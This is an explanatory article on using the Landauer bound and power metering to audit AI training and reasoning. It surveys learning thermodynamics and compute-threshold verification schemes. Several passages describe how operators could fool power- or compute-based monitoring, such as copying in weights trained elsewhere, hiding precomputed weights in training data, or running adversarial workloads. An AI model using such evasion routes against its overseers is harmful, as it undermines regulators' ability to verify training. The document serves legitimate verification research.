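# Energy measurement as evidence of how much an AI system has learned or deliberated

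## The idea of auditing an AI system by its energy use

Auditing an AI system by its energy use would mean using a power meter outside the computer to infer how much the system has learned. A system has to store what it learns in a physical object, in practice a great many memory cells on a chip. Changing what the cells hold usually erases what they held before, and thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat that erasure releases. That heat comes from electricity, which anyone with access to the supply cable can measure without looking at the model, its data or its code. A regulator who doubts a company's account of what its data centre did last month might therefore hope to get a better one from the meter.

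Many language models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning takes more electricity, so electricity use might also seem to show how much a model deliberated. For both learning and deliberation, how much computation ran, what kind it was, and how much the system learned from it are separate questions, and an energy reading could answer one without answering the others.

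### Bits, entropy and the Landauer bound

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Where the possibilities are not equally likely, the usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is mostly predictable. Suppose a forecasting program puts the chance of rain at 50%, then raises it to 90% after taking in a barometer reading. Its uncertainty about rain drops from 1 bit to 0.47. A belief update is a change like this in the probabilities a system assigns, or in the stored numbers that encode them. The word "belief" does not imply consciousness. A program that moves from 90% to 50% has learned that its confidence was misplaced, but its entropy has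 risen, so a fall in entropy is not by itself a measure of learning.

The link to energy runs through erasure. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, which means forcing a memory cell to a standard value such as 0 whatever it held before, must release some heat. Afterwards nobody can work out from the cell what it used to hold. A computing step with this property, an output from which one cannot recover the input, is logically irreversible. The Landauer bound puts the average heat released at no less than

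k_B T ln 2 per erased bit,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the value that *Dissipative Learning* (2026), a paper on the thermodynamics of adaptive systems, also gives. The charge falls on erasure and not on computing as such. Charles Bennett later showed that a computer could in principle run reversibly and avoid the charge until someone clears its memory. Ordinary computers do nothing of the kind and discard intermediate results all the time.

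### Weights, training and inference

The knowledge of a neural network sits in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large language models have billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and each step has a fixed anatomy, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write down as a pair of equations that an inspector could hold training code to:

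gᵢ = ∇_W L(f_Wᵢ(Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

In the forward pass, the network f processes a batch of data Xᵢ using its current weights Wᵢ, and a loss function L measures the error. The backward pass computes the gradient gᵢ, which gives how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser update then applies a rule u to the gradients so far and overwrites the old weights with new ones.

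Erasure is not specific to learning, because a processor constantly overwrites its working memory during both training and inference (running the finished model to get output). The physics of erasure looks relevant to learning because training also overwrites the model's weights, whereas inference needs only the forward pass and leaves them unchanged.

The size of a computation can be measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that a backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as a forward pass. Training on a piece of text requires both passes, so it takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading the text, which requires only a forward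 pass.

### Compute thresholds and the case for outside verification

Regulators already write rules in terms of operation counts. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak rate of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used data-centre chip, as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

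The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in a "systemic risk" class with extra duties. More than 30 models had passed this threshold by May 2026, by a count from the research group Epoch AI that Tech Jacks Solutions cites. EU legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delays mainly affect "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the legal news site Mondaq. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or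 €15 million.

Yet the companies themselves report the figure that enforcement depends on. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, say this is because no technical means of verifying training exists. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), however, lists the amount of compute, and its split between training and inference, among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

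*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the fullest early statement of the problem. It involves an operator, who runs the hardware, and a verifier, who checks what runs on it. Shavit assumes that the operator may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Law-abiding companies would pose little difficulty, but criminals, careless firms and rival governments might if they expect nobody to notice. A national regulator can demand records and impose penalties, but a state considering a treaty with a rival needs some other reason to trust that the rival will comply, and may not sign without one.

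Shavit's precedent is the inspection of nuclear programmes. The same types of centrifuge produce uranium for reactors and for bombs, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on international inspectors to distinguish the two uses. Like enrichment, large AI training runs leave a big physical footprint that does not reveal their purpose, with hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Total training compute appeals to rule-makers because it has tracked capability fairly well, though Shavit concedes that nobody can yet use it to predict reliably what a model will be able to do.

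Shavit's own design has the chips' firmware save occasional snapshots of the weights, which inspectors compare with a record of the training run. It doesn't use power meters, but the scheme of Baker and colleagues does. They split verification into checking that the operator's declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that nothing else ran. For the second check, a verifier could add up the declared work and compare the sum with a total estimated from sensors, including meters on the power supply. They propose accounting for compute rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses that tracking all of it would intrude on far more than AI. Meters appeal to Kimpson and colleagues because the signal never passes through the operator's silicon or software, as it does with on-chip telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and clock speed that a processor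 reports about itself.

### Two literatures that have not quite met

No one appears to have published a proposal to audit AI systems using the Landauer bound. The idea combines research on the thermodynamics of learning with research on verifying compliance with compute rules, which have developed mostly separately.

On the thermodynamic side the nearest relative is a measure of efficiency. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define the amount a system learns in one episode as

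ΔI = I(W_post ; Z | W_pre),

the number of bits that its memory after the episode carries about some hidden structure Z in its environment, beyond what the memory carried before. They divide this by the joules spent. If the system keeps reusing the same memory, and some further assumptions hold, it can gain at most one bit for every k_B T ln 2 joules of heat. But they intend the ratio for comparing machines on a fixed benchmark, where the experimenter has chosen Z and so knows what there was to learn. An auditor knows the joules and wants the bits, without any agreed Z. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, likewise brings Landauer's principle into a measure of efficiency, and *AI Work Quantization Model* (2025) builds it into a measure of computational effort.

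Some of this work is encouraging for the audit idea. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses an idealised network whose layers interact like elastic parts. In the limit of very slow operation, inference in this network is reversible and releases no heat, while training releases heat at any speed. An auditor would want this difference, but the heat from training grows with the number of parameters and the size of the training set. It therefore reflects the amount of training, and even if a network learned nothing new from going through the same page a million times, it would presumably release heat on every pass.

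Other authors are more cautious. *Kernel Dynamics under Path Entropy Maximization* (2026) derives a Landauer-type bound for changes in the distinctions an agent can draw, but warns against treating every abstract conceptual change as a quantity of heat. Gamal Eldin (2026) goes further in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, arguing that present-day language models obey the Landauer bound, as all hardware must, but that their own error signal does not affect how much energy they use during inference.

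The verification literature measures power use but does not address learning. Two hobby-scale prototypes aimed to estimate the number of training operations. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* added power monitoring to such an estimate on a small single-board computer, and *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* extended the method to a pair of data-centre chips and tested it against adversarial workloads. Kimpson and colleagues also aim to estimate the number of operations, while Rahman and Tajdari ask whether a chip is training a model at all.

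### The chain of inferences

Put together, the proposal rests on a chain:

belief update → erased bits → operations → joules → meter reading

The link between learning and energy use is plausible. When a system changes its beliefs, it erases some old memory contents. The processor does this through arithmetic and storage steps, which use energy that a meter records. But an auditor has to work backwards from the meter reading to the change in beliefs, and this may not be possible even if each step holds. If many different causes produce the same reading, the auditor cannot tell from it which one occurred.

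A meter on a building's supply measures the total electricity used by the chips, fans, cooling plant and idle machines. The same total can come from heavily loaded chips in an efficient building or lightly loaded chips in an inefficient one.

Suppose the auditor has isolated the chips' share. Baker and colleagues express the next step as an integral over the period of interest, which in slightly different notation is

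N = ∫ P(t) e(t) dt,

with N the number of operations, P the power and e the operations the chip gets out of each joule. The trouble is e. It shifts with the number format, the cooling, the clock speed and the traffic to and from memory, and the operator controls most of these. A chip may also be working at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its peak rate. Kimpson and colleagues state the difficulty in general form: a little computation at a high energy cost per operation and a lot of it at a low cost can draw exactly the same power, so the mapping from workload to power has no inverse.

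Even an exact count of operations would not determine the number of bits that matter. Training programs often recompute intermediate results during the backward pass, because fetching stored copies can be slower. This repeated arithmetic overwrites working memory again without adding to what the model has learned.

The number of bits a system erases is not a reliable measure of how much its beliefs have changed. A program that repeatedly fills a memory with random numbers can erase any number of bits and learn nothing. Learning without erasure is also possible, at least in theory. Takahashi and Hayashi imagine a memory of n cells that arrives already blank. A reversible operation copies n bits of information about the environment into it, and the heat released can be arbitrarily small because the cells were blanked elsewhere, and the heat from blanking them was released there. Something similar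 can happen on a much larger scale. An operator can copy in weights that another data centre spent months training, which changes the system's "beliefs" enormously but uses only the energy of a file transfer. Baker and colleagues worry about a related cheat, in which precomputed weights are hidden in the training data.

Another problem is that measured heat gives only an upper limit on the number of bits erased, since the Landauer bound is the minimum heat that erasing a given number of bits must release. A machine that has released one joule at 300 kelvin has erased at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and possibly none that had to do with learning. This limit is too high to be useful. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the bound would allow one joule to erase the whole model about twenty million times.

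## The minimum energy cost of changing a belief

The usual form of the Landauer bound applies when a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 beforehand and certain to hold 0 afterwards. Evidence seldom settles a question so completely, but a more general version of the bound also covers partial changes, such as a rise in the probability of rain from 50% to 90%. This version follows from the second law of thermodynamics in a few lines.

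### Deriving the generalised bound

Take a memory with several possible states, all of the same energy and otherwise alike. It sits in a bath, the physicist's word for surroundings so large that heat from the memory does not change their temperature T. If the memory's Shannon entropy is H bits, its physical entropy includes a contribution of k_B ln 2 × H, where the factor k_B ln 2 converts bits into joules per kelvin. Some process now changes the probabilities of the states, so that the entropy goes from H_before to H_after, and heat Q flows into the bath. This heat raises the bath's entropy by Q/T. By the second law, the entropy of the memory and the bath together cannot fall on average:

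k_B ln 2 (H_after − H_before) + Q/T ≥ 0

Multiplying by T and rearranging gives the generalised Landauer bound:

Q ≥ k_B T ln 2 (H_before − H_after)

Erasing a completely random bit reduces H from 1 to 0, which gives the familiar k_B T ln 2. Under the condition of equal energies, the memory's own energy stays the same, so whatever drives the process (in practice a power supply) must provide all of the heat Q. Without that condition, the memory could drop into a lower-energy state and release energy it had stored earlier.

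Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, use the same inequality in a form that allows for several baths. They work with entropy production, σ, which is the total rise in entropy in units of k_B. With one bath, the heat is then

Q = k_B T [ln 2 (H_before − H_after) + σ], with σ ≥ 0.

The entropy difference depends only on the initial and final probabilities, whereas entropy production, σ, depends on how the machine gets from one to the other. Thermodynamics puts no upper limit on σ. Measured heat therefore gives an upper limit on the number of bits erased but no lower limit, which would require a maximum for σ.

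### From 50% to 90%

Suppose the memory is a single particle in one of two wells, where the left well stands for rain and the right well for no rain. At first the particle is equally likely to be in either. A slow push then shifts the odds, so that it ends up on the left with probability 0.9. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a drop of 0.531 bits, and the minimum heat at 300 kelvin is

0.531 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

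The same formula gives some odder results for other changes:

| Change in the probability of rain | Fall in entropy | Minimum heat at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.531 bits | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 90% to 99% | 0.388 bits | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| 90% to 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% to 50% | −0.531 bits | −1.5 × 10⁻²¹ J |

The minimum energy needed to reverse an opinion completely, from 90% to 10%, is zero, because one could in principle swap the two wells slowly without losing any energy. In the last row the minimum is negative, which means that a memory can absorb heat from its surroundings as it becomes less certain. So even in this ideal setting, the bound depends on the change in uncertainty, which can be zero when the belief has changed a great deal. A digital computer stores the number 0.9 itself, in cells that are each definitely 0 or 1, rather than representing the belief as the odds of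 a particle's position.

### The experimental test

These amounts of heat are so small that the bound went untested for fifty years. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) reported the first test, by a team in Lyon, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The team stored one bit in the position of a silica bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser beam jumping between two nearby points 10,000 times a second created two wells that could trap the bead, one for 0 and one for 1.

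To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier between the wells was only 2.2 k_B T high. At that height, random thermal motion carries the bead across about once every ten seconds. They then moved the cell of water sideways, so that drag pushed the bead towards well 0 whichever well it started in, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each setting.

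The average heat fell as the push became slower. The results fitted a curve of the form A + B/τ, where τ is the duration of the push. The fitted value of A was 0.72 k_B T, close to the theoretical k_B T ln 2 ≈ 0.693 k_B T, and each measurement had error bars of 0.15 k_B T. Some individual runs released less heat than the Landauer bound, and a few absorbed heat, but the bound applies only to averages, so these runs don't violate it.

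One setting came close to testing the generalised bound. With a weak push lasting 40 seconds, the bead ended in the correct well only about 80% of the time. The bound for going from 50/50 to 80/20 is 0.19 k_B T, and Bérut and colleagues measured an average of 0.26 k_B T.

The team calculated this heat from the bead's path and the forces on it rather than measuring it directly. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) also relies on the particle's trajectory, which avoids having to detect 10⁻²¹ joules. The laser ran at 15 milliwatts during the push, so in 40 seconds it delivered about 0.6 joules, or about 2 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer bound for the one bit in the trap. A meter on the laser would have given a correct upper limit on the information erased, but it would not have shown whether the bead had moved.

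### Measurement and erasure

A system that changes its beliefs in response to evidence has to record the evidence and eventually clear that record to reuse the memory. Physicists long disagreed about which of these steps must dissipate energy. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) defends the view that recording need not. Copying a value x into a blank register y amounts to the instruction y := y + x, which y := y − x undoes exactly, so no information is lost. The machine must dissipate energy only when it clears the record without another copy to compare it with.

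Bennett also counts some steps as erasure even though no instruction deletes anything. Suppose a program runs one of two subroutines, depending on what it observed, and then returns to the same line of code. If the machine keeps no trace of which subroutine it ran, two possible histories have merged into one, and the bound applies. He adds that the entropy may scramble the arrangement of something in the surroundings instead of leaving as heat, and a thermometer would not detect that.

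Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, worked out how the cost divides between the two steps. Their formulas use mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let I be the mutual information between the memory and the thing it has measured, H the entropy of the recorded result, and ΔF the average change in the memory's free energy, the energy it could give back as work. With H and I in bits, the minimum work is

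measurement: W ≥ −k_B T ln 2 (H − I) + ΔF

erasure: W ≥ k_B T ln 2 × H − ΔF

total: W ≥ k_B T ln 2 × I

Only the total work of recording and erasing a bit has a fixed minimum. A designer can shift work from one step to the other by building a memory with two unequal states. In Sagawa and Ueda's example, a single molecule sits in one of two boxes, and the box for 0 has four times the volume of the box for 1. Erasing a random bit from this memory takes no work on average, because the room the molecule gains in returning to 0 makes up for the lost bit. Recording a result then takes the full minimum of k_B T ln 2.

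The minimum energy also depends on whether one counts the work of preparing the memory. *The Minimal Work Cost of Information Processing* (2012) finds that a measurement requires work if this preparation is included, but none if the memory starts in a pure, fully known state.

For a complete cycle, in which the machine measures, uses the result and returns its memory to the starting state, dividing through by k_B T ln 2 gives

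I ≤ W / (k_B T ln 2).

The energy spent is therefore a ceiling on the information acquired, as it is on the bits erased, and not an estimate of it.

Shettell and Auffèves (2026), in *Entropic Efficiency of Bayesian Inference Protocols*, apply this reasoning to belief updating. Their ideal machine measures something, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence) and then erases the measurement record. The update can run reversibly and use no energy, so only the erasure must use any. They define efficiency as the information gained divided by the minimum energy needed for erasure, both expressed in bits, and it can't exceed 1. Noise and unused information in the memory both lower it.

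With repeated measurements, the minimum energy a machine needs to reach the same belief can vary widely, depending on how it clears its records. Suppose a perfect sensor looks at the same fair coin ten times. The first look provides one bit, and the other nine provide no new information. Clearing the ten records separately takes at least 10 k_B T ln 2 of energy, but the minimum is only k_B T ln 2 if the machine uses the agreement between the records to clear them jointly. In Shettell and Auffèves's example, which has a noisy sensor, the efficiency of separate clearing falls towards zero as measurements accumulate, while that of joint clearing approaches 1.

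### Heat and learning in a model neuron

The closest theorists have come to a Landauer bound for learning is a pair of papers about a perceptron, a network with a single artificial neuron. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, treat the perceptron's weights as physical objects that jitter with thermal motion. The neuron receives patterns of N inputs, each +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a label, +1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on the sum. Training should make this predicted label ŷ match the true label y, which the experimenter chose at random for each pattern.

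In the simplest case there is one weight w and one pattern, and the weight moves according to

dw/dt = −w + f + ζ.

The term −w acts like a spring that pulls the weight back towards zero, ζ is thermal noise, and f is the force that the learning algorithm exerts. Goldt and Seifert measure what the neuron has learned by the mutual information between true and predicted labels, I(y ; ŷ). They prove that

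I(y ; ŷ) ≤ ΔS(w) + ΔQ/(k_B T),

where ΔS(w) is the rise in the weight's entropy and ΔQ the heat it releases. Information here is in natural units, so one bit counts as ln 2 = 0.693. With more weights and patterns, the information summed over all patterns is at most the right-hand side summed over all weights. The proof covers any algorithm without feedback. The efficiency of learning is then

η = I(y ; ŷ) / [ΔS(w) + ΔQ/(k_B T)] ≤ 1.

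The entropy term is needed because learning can make a weight more random, which may seem backwards. Before training, the weight fluctuates around zero. Afterwards it fluctuates around a positive or a negative value, depending on the label. To someone who doesn't know the label, the weight could now be in either of two places, so its entropy has risen by up to one bit. This rise can account for everything the neuron has learned without any heat, just as Bennett's blank register can take in a copy without releasing heat. Heat alone therefore sets an upper limit on what was learned only if the memory returns to its starting state. Otherwise the limit must also include the entropy the memory has gained.

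Goldt and Seifert first analyse Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience that strengthens the connection between neurons that fire together. If the learning force builds up steadily over a time τ to a final strength ν, the heat is

ΔQ = k_B T ν² (e^(−τ) + τ − 1) / τ²,

with time in units of how long the weight takes to settle. For a final strength of 4, applying the force all at once releases 8 k_B T. Spreading it over 100 time units releases about 0.16 k_B T. The weight ends up with the same probability distribution and the neuron has learned exactly as much, but the heat differs by a factor of fifty. In a large network with many patterns, the efficiency of Hebbian learning stays below 1 even in the limit of no heat, because the rule fails to use all the information in its examples.

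Random labels can only be memorised. To study generalisation, Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, take the labels from a "teacher", a second perceptron with fixed weights, and measure how well the student predicts the labels of inputs it hasn't seen. If the student gets a fraction ε of them wrong, and its predictions are free of noise, it has learned 1 − H(ε) bits, where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For example, a student that errs one time in ten has learned 0.531 bits. In the two cases they treat, a single weight and a very large network, this information is at most the entropy rise of a single weight plus the heat it dissipates.

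They compare three algorithms. Hebbian learning changes the weights after every example. The Perceptron algorithm changes them only after a mistake, as does AdaTron, which makes larger changes when the wrong answer was more confident. With a single weight, Hebbian learning makes the fewest errors, but the heat it produces grows with the square of the learning rate, so its efficiency soon falls sharply as the rate increases. The Perceptron algorithm is the most efficient at high learning rates and makes fewer errors than AdaTron.

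In large networks, by contrast, the weights never come to rest, because each example pushes a given weight partly in the right direction and partly at random. The weights keep releasing heat at a steady rate long after the network has stopped improving. The total heat therefore grows while the information learned stays constant, so the inequality remains true but becomes less and less informative. Goldt and Seifert recover a useful limit by replacing total heat with "excess" heat, which leaves out the heat needed to maintain the steady state. By this measure, the best efficiency of all three algorithms is about 0.2. Calculating excess heat requires the probability distribution of the weights in the steady state, which is available in a model, but an auditor's meter records only the total heat.

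AdaTron can also fail. Above a critical learning rate, its error rate can rise to one half, so the student does no better than chance even though its weights still receive pushes and release heat.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning*, lower the ceiling further for systems that learn continuously in a steady state. They define efficiency as the rate of learning divided by the rate R at which entropy flows into the environment, and they show that

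η ≤ 1 − R/Θ.

Here Θ is an activity factor that reflects how often the system jumps between its states and how much energy each jump exchanges. One of their examples is a protein inside a living cell that tracks whether a chemical outside is scarce or plentiful. When the concentration changes very slowly, the protein is most efficient, but its learning and fuel use both nearly stop. When the concentration changes too fast for the protein to track, fuel use approaches its maximum and the rate of learning approaches zero.

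### Heat from useless memories

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, came at the problem from the other side, by working out what the wasted energy itself corresponds to. They consider a system with state s_t that responds to a changing signal x_t from its environment. At any moment the state carries some information about the present signal, I_mem, and some about the next value of the signal, I_pred. Whatever is in the first quantity and not in the second is memory that doesn't help with prediction, which they call nostalgia. For the average work lost beyond recovery when the signal changes, they derive an exact equation:

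W_diss = k_B T ln 2 (I_mem − I_pred)

Suppose a sensor keeps a perfect one-bit copy of a signal. If the signal is a coin toss each time, the copy provides no information about the next toss, and every change wastes k_B T ln 2. If the signal repeats its last value nine times in ten, the copy provides 0.531 bits about the next value. The other 0.469 bits are nostalgia and waste about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the signal never changes, no energy is wasted.

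This equation is exact, as an auditor would want, but it relates energy to the wrong kind of information. More waste means more useless memory, and zero waste could come from a perfect predictor or from a system that remembers nothing. The derivation also assumes that the system always responds to signals by the same rules, which fits a sensor with a memory but not a network in training, whose rules change as it learns.

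The equation covers only the moments when the signal changes. Between changes, the system relaxes and can dissipate more energy, so the summed nostalgia is a lower bound on the total dissipation over a whole run. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied how close this bound is to the actual dissipation in simple models. Nostalgia accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes extremely slowly, but only part of it at ordinary speeds. Still and colleagues also combine their result with Landauer's principle to show that the heat released is at least k_B T ln 2 times the sum of the bits erased and the nostalgia. A device with memory can therefore reach the Landauer bound only if everything it remembers is useful for prediction.

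### The cost of speed

The minimum of 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules for going from 50% to 90% assumes unlimited time. A process that has to finish produces extra entropy, and Wolpert and colleagues give a lower limit for it, which holds under certain technical conditions:

σ ≥ (Σ |p_start − p_end|)² / (2A)

The sum adds up how much each state's probability has changed, and A is the average number of jumps the memory makes between states during the process. In the rain example, each of the two probabilities changes by 0.4, so the sum is 0.8 and σ is at least 0.32/A. If the particle makes ten jumps on average, the extra heat is at least 0.03 k_B T, a small addition to the minimum of 0.37 k_B T. If it makes only one, the extra heat is at least 0.32 k_B T, which almost doubles the minimum. The bead in Lyon also released more heat when the erasure was faster. With the constant part of the curve fixed at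 ln 2, the fit gave B = 8.15 k_B T seconds, so a ten-second erasure released about 0.8 k_B T on top of the Landauer bound of 0.69 k_B T.

### Mismatch cost

Slowness does not remove every extra cost. An erasing device can be perfectly efficient for one distribution of inputs, q, and will then waste energy on any other distribution p that it does not treat as equivalent. The extra entropy production is the mismatch cost:

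σ(p) − σ(q) = D(p_start‖q_start) − D(p_end‖q_end)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far the distribution p is from the distribution q, and is zero when they are the same.

A device that resets cells to 0 and wastes no energy when 0s and 1s are equally likely will waste some on cells that already hold 0 nine times in ten. The first divergence is then 0.37, and the second is zero because every cell ends at 0 whatever it held before. The mismatch cost is therefore 0.37 k_B T. Removing the cells' entropy, which is only 0.469 bits, accounts for another 0.32 k_B T, so the total is 0.69 k_B T, the same heat as for random cells. Cells that all held 0 from the start would also release this amount, although the reset removed no information from them. Bennett makes the same point when he calls it wasteful to erase data that one already knows.

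This ideal device releases a fixed amount of heat per reset, so a meter would measure the number of resets rather than the amount of information. Wolpert and colleagues argue that ordinary digital computers cannot avoid this kind of loss. A clocked chip repeats the same physical process in every cycle while the distribution of its data changes, so the process cannot be efficient for every distribution. Clearing correlated bits one at a time causes a similar loss. They consider the Landauer bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because entropy production accounts for nearly all the heat.

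### Recent work on inference in finite time

Research on the energy required for fast inference is still new. *Thermodynamically Optimal Information Gain in Finite Time Measurement* (2023) adds a term for speed to the minimum energy needed to acquire a given amount of mutual information, and the term disappears as the time allowed grows. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule, because a machine can approach zero dissipation only by taking ever longer.

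In the conference abstract *Optimal finite-time statistical inference*, Krishnan and Frim say the minimum energy needed to update a belief is largely unexplored. They are developing a simple model to find the way of rewriting a memory that wastes the least energy, as an energy-optimal counterpart to Bayes' rule, which is statistically optimal.

*When Information Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates the minimum energy needed to write the result of an inference into a one-bit memory within a fixed time, accurately enough that someone reading the memory can guess the right answer with no more than a given error rate. Reaching that accuracy requires the memory to hold a minimum number of bits of information about the answer, but a memory can hold that many bits and still be less accurate. For example, a memory that starts at 0 and flips to 1 only in a few clear-cut cases can hold as much information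 as one that is moderately reliable in all cases, yet lead to more wrong guesses. The minimum energy for a given accuracy is therefore at least as high as the minimum for storing the corresponding number of bits, but it can't be calculated from the number of bits alone.

The model leaves out the energy needed to obtain the data, run the controller, retain the result, read it and later reset the memory. A meter on a real machine would include all of these. For retention, *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (2026) derives a minimum rate of entropy production for each bit of a memory that needs constant repair because noise corrupts it. The longer such a memory holds a belief, the more energy it uses, even if the belief never changes.

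## What the minimum counts when beliefs are stored as numbers

Unlike the particle in two wells, a chip stores a belief about rain as a number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, 0.5 is the string 0011111100000000 and 0.9, rounded to 0.898, is 0011111101100110. Raising the forecast from 50% to 90% flips four of the sixteen cells.

### Represented and physical entropy

The represented entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution that the stored number describes. In this example, it falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. The second law limits only the physical entropy, which is the uncertainty about which string the cells contain.

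If the cells are certain to hold the string for 0.5, a device can change it to the string for 0.9 by flipping four cells, and can undo the change by flipping them again. The physical entropy stays at zero, so the minimum heat is also zero. If the cells are instead equally likely to hold any of the 65,536 possible strings, overwriting them releases at least 16 k_B T ln 2 of heat, or 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. That is thirty times the minimum for the particle, and it is the same whether the new number is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1.

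Physical entropy therefore depends on the range of contents the device must be ready for. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, stress that thermodynamic cost is a property of a distribution of inputs, so there is in general no sensible "worst-case input" like the one computer scientists use for running times. For a single string, Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, surveys a substitute called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A file with a million binary digits of π looks random, but a short program generates it. A reversible machine can recompute the digits, cancel the file against them and then erase only the program. However, the time needed to find the shortest program may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

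A trained model's weights are a string of this kind. An operator who still has the data, the training code and the random seed could in principle recompute the weights and cancel them, so the minimum heat for deleting a model depends on what else the operator has kept.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, familiar from the mismatch cost, is also a common measure of how far a belief has moved. In bits, it is

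D(new‖old) = Σ p_new log₂(p_new / p_old)

Multiplying the divergence by k_B T ln 2 does not generally give the minimum heat. For a change from 50% to 90%, the divergence equals the fall in entropy, 0.531 bits, because the starting belief is 50%. Going from 90% to 99% gives a divergence of only 0.10 bits, although the entropy falls by 0.39 bits. Reversing an opinion from 90% to 10% gives a divergence of 2.54 bits, but the minimum heat is zero because the entropy does not change.

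The divergence does equal a minimum amount of work for one kind of memory. Suppose that the state of the memory itself embodies the belief, that the old belief is the distribution the memory settles into when left alone, and that its energy levels are the same at the end as at the start. In thermal equilibrium a state with probability p has energy −k_B T ln p, up to a constant. Adding the change in average energy to the minimum heat then gives

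W ≥ k_B T ln 2 × D(new‖old).

If the wells are tilted so that the particle naturally spends 90% of its time on the left, reducing that to 10% takes at least 7.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The particle drifts back as soon as it can cross the barrier. Stored numbers do not drift back in this way, because a chip holds the bit string for 0.1 as stably as the one for 0.9.

The mismatch cost is also an amount of heat that depends on Kullback–Leibler divergences. *The Stochastic Thermodynamics of Computation* (2019) notes that the literature has called it "dissipation due to incorrect priors". But this "prior" is a property of the hardware, the distribution of inputs for which the device wastes the least energy. A model's beliefs could be wildly wrong even if the chip's prior exactly matched the inputs the chip received.

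### Joules and analogies

Many papers on learning use terms from the physics of heat for quantities that no instrument could detect. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (Hyland and Albarracin, 2025) models why people resist evidence. Its agents weigh the usefulness of a belief against the effort of adopting it, represented by D(new‖old). The model reproduces confirmation bias and attitude polarisation, but the effort is a term in a decision rule rather than a measurable energy. Hyland and Albarracin consider it still unclear how much the physical energy needed to change a belief contributes to human stubbornness.

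*The Thermodynamics of Attention* (2026) derives a "Landauer-type" bound for attention, the mechanism many current models use to weigh parts of their input against each other. In this framework, "heat" is the entropic cost of ordering the attention, "work" is the information gained about the target, and the bound concerns the fall in the loss. The bound held in all 625 configurations of a small image model trained from scratch, and testing it did not require measuring electricity use. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) takes a theorem about how fast physical systems can change and applies it to the movement of weights during training. Entropy production in this analysis depends on the learning rate and on how the loss varies with the weights, so the same run would have the same entropy production regardless of the chip's efficiency.

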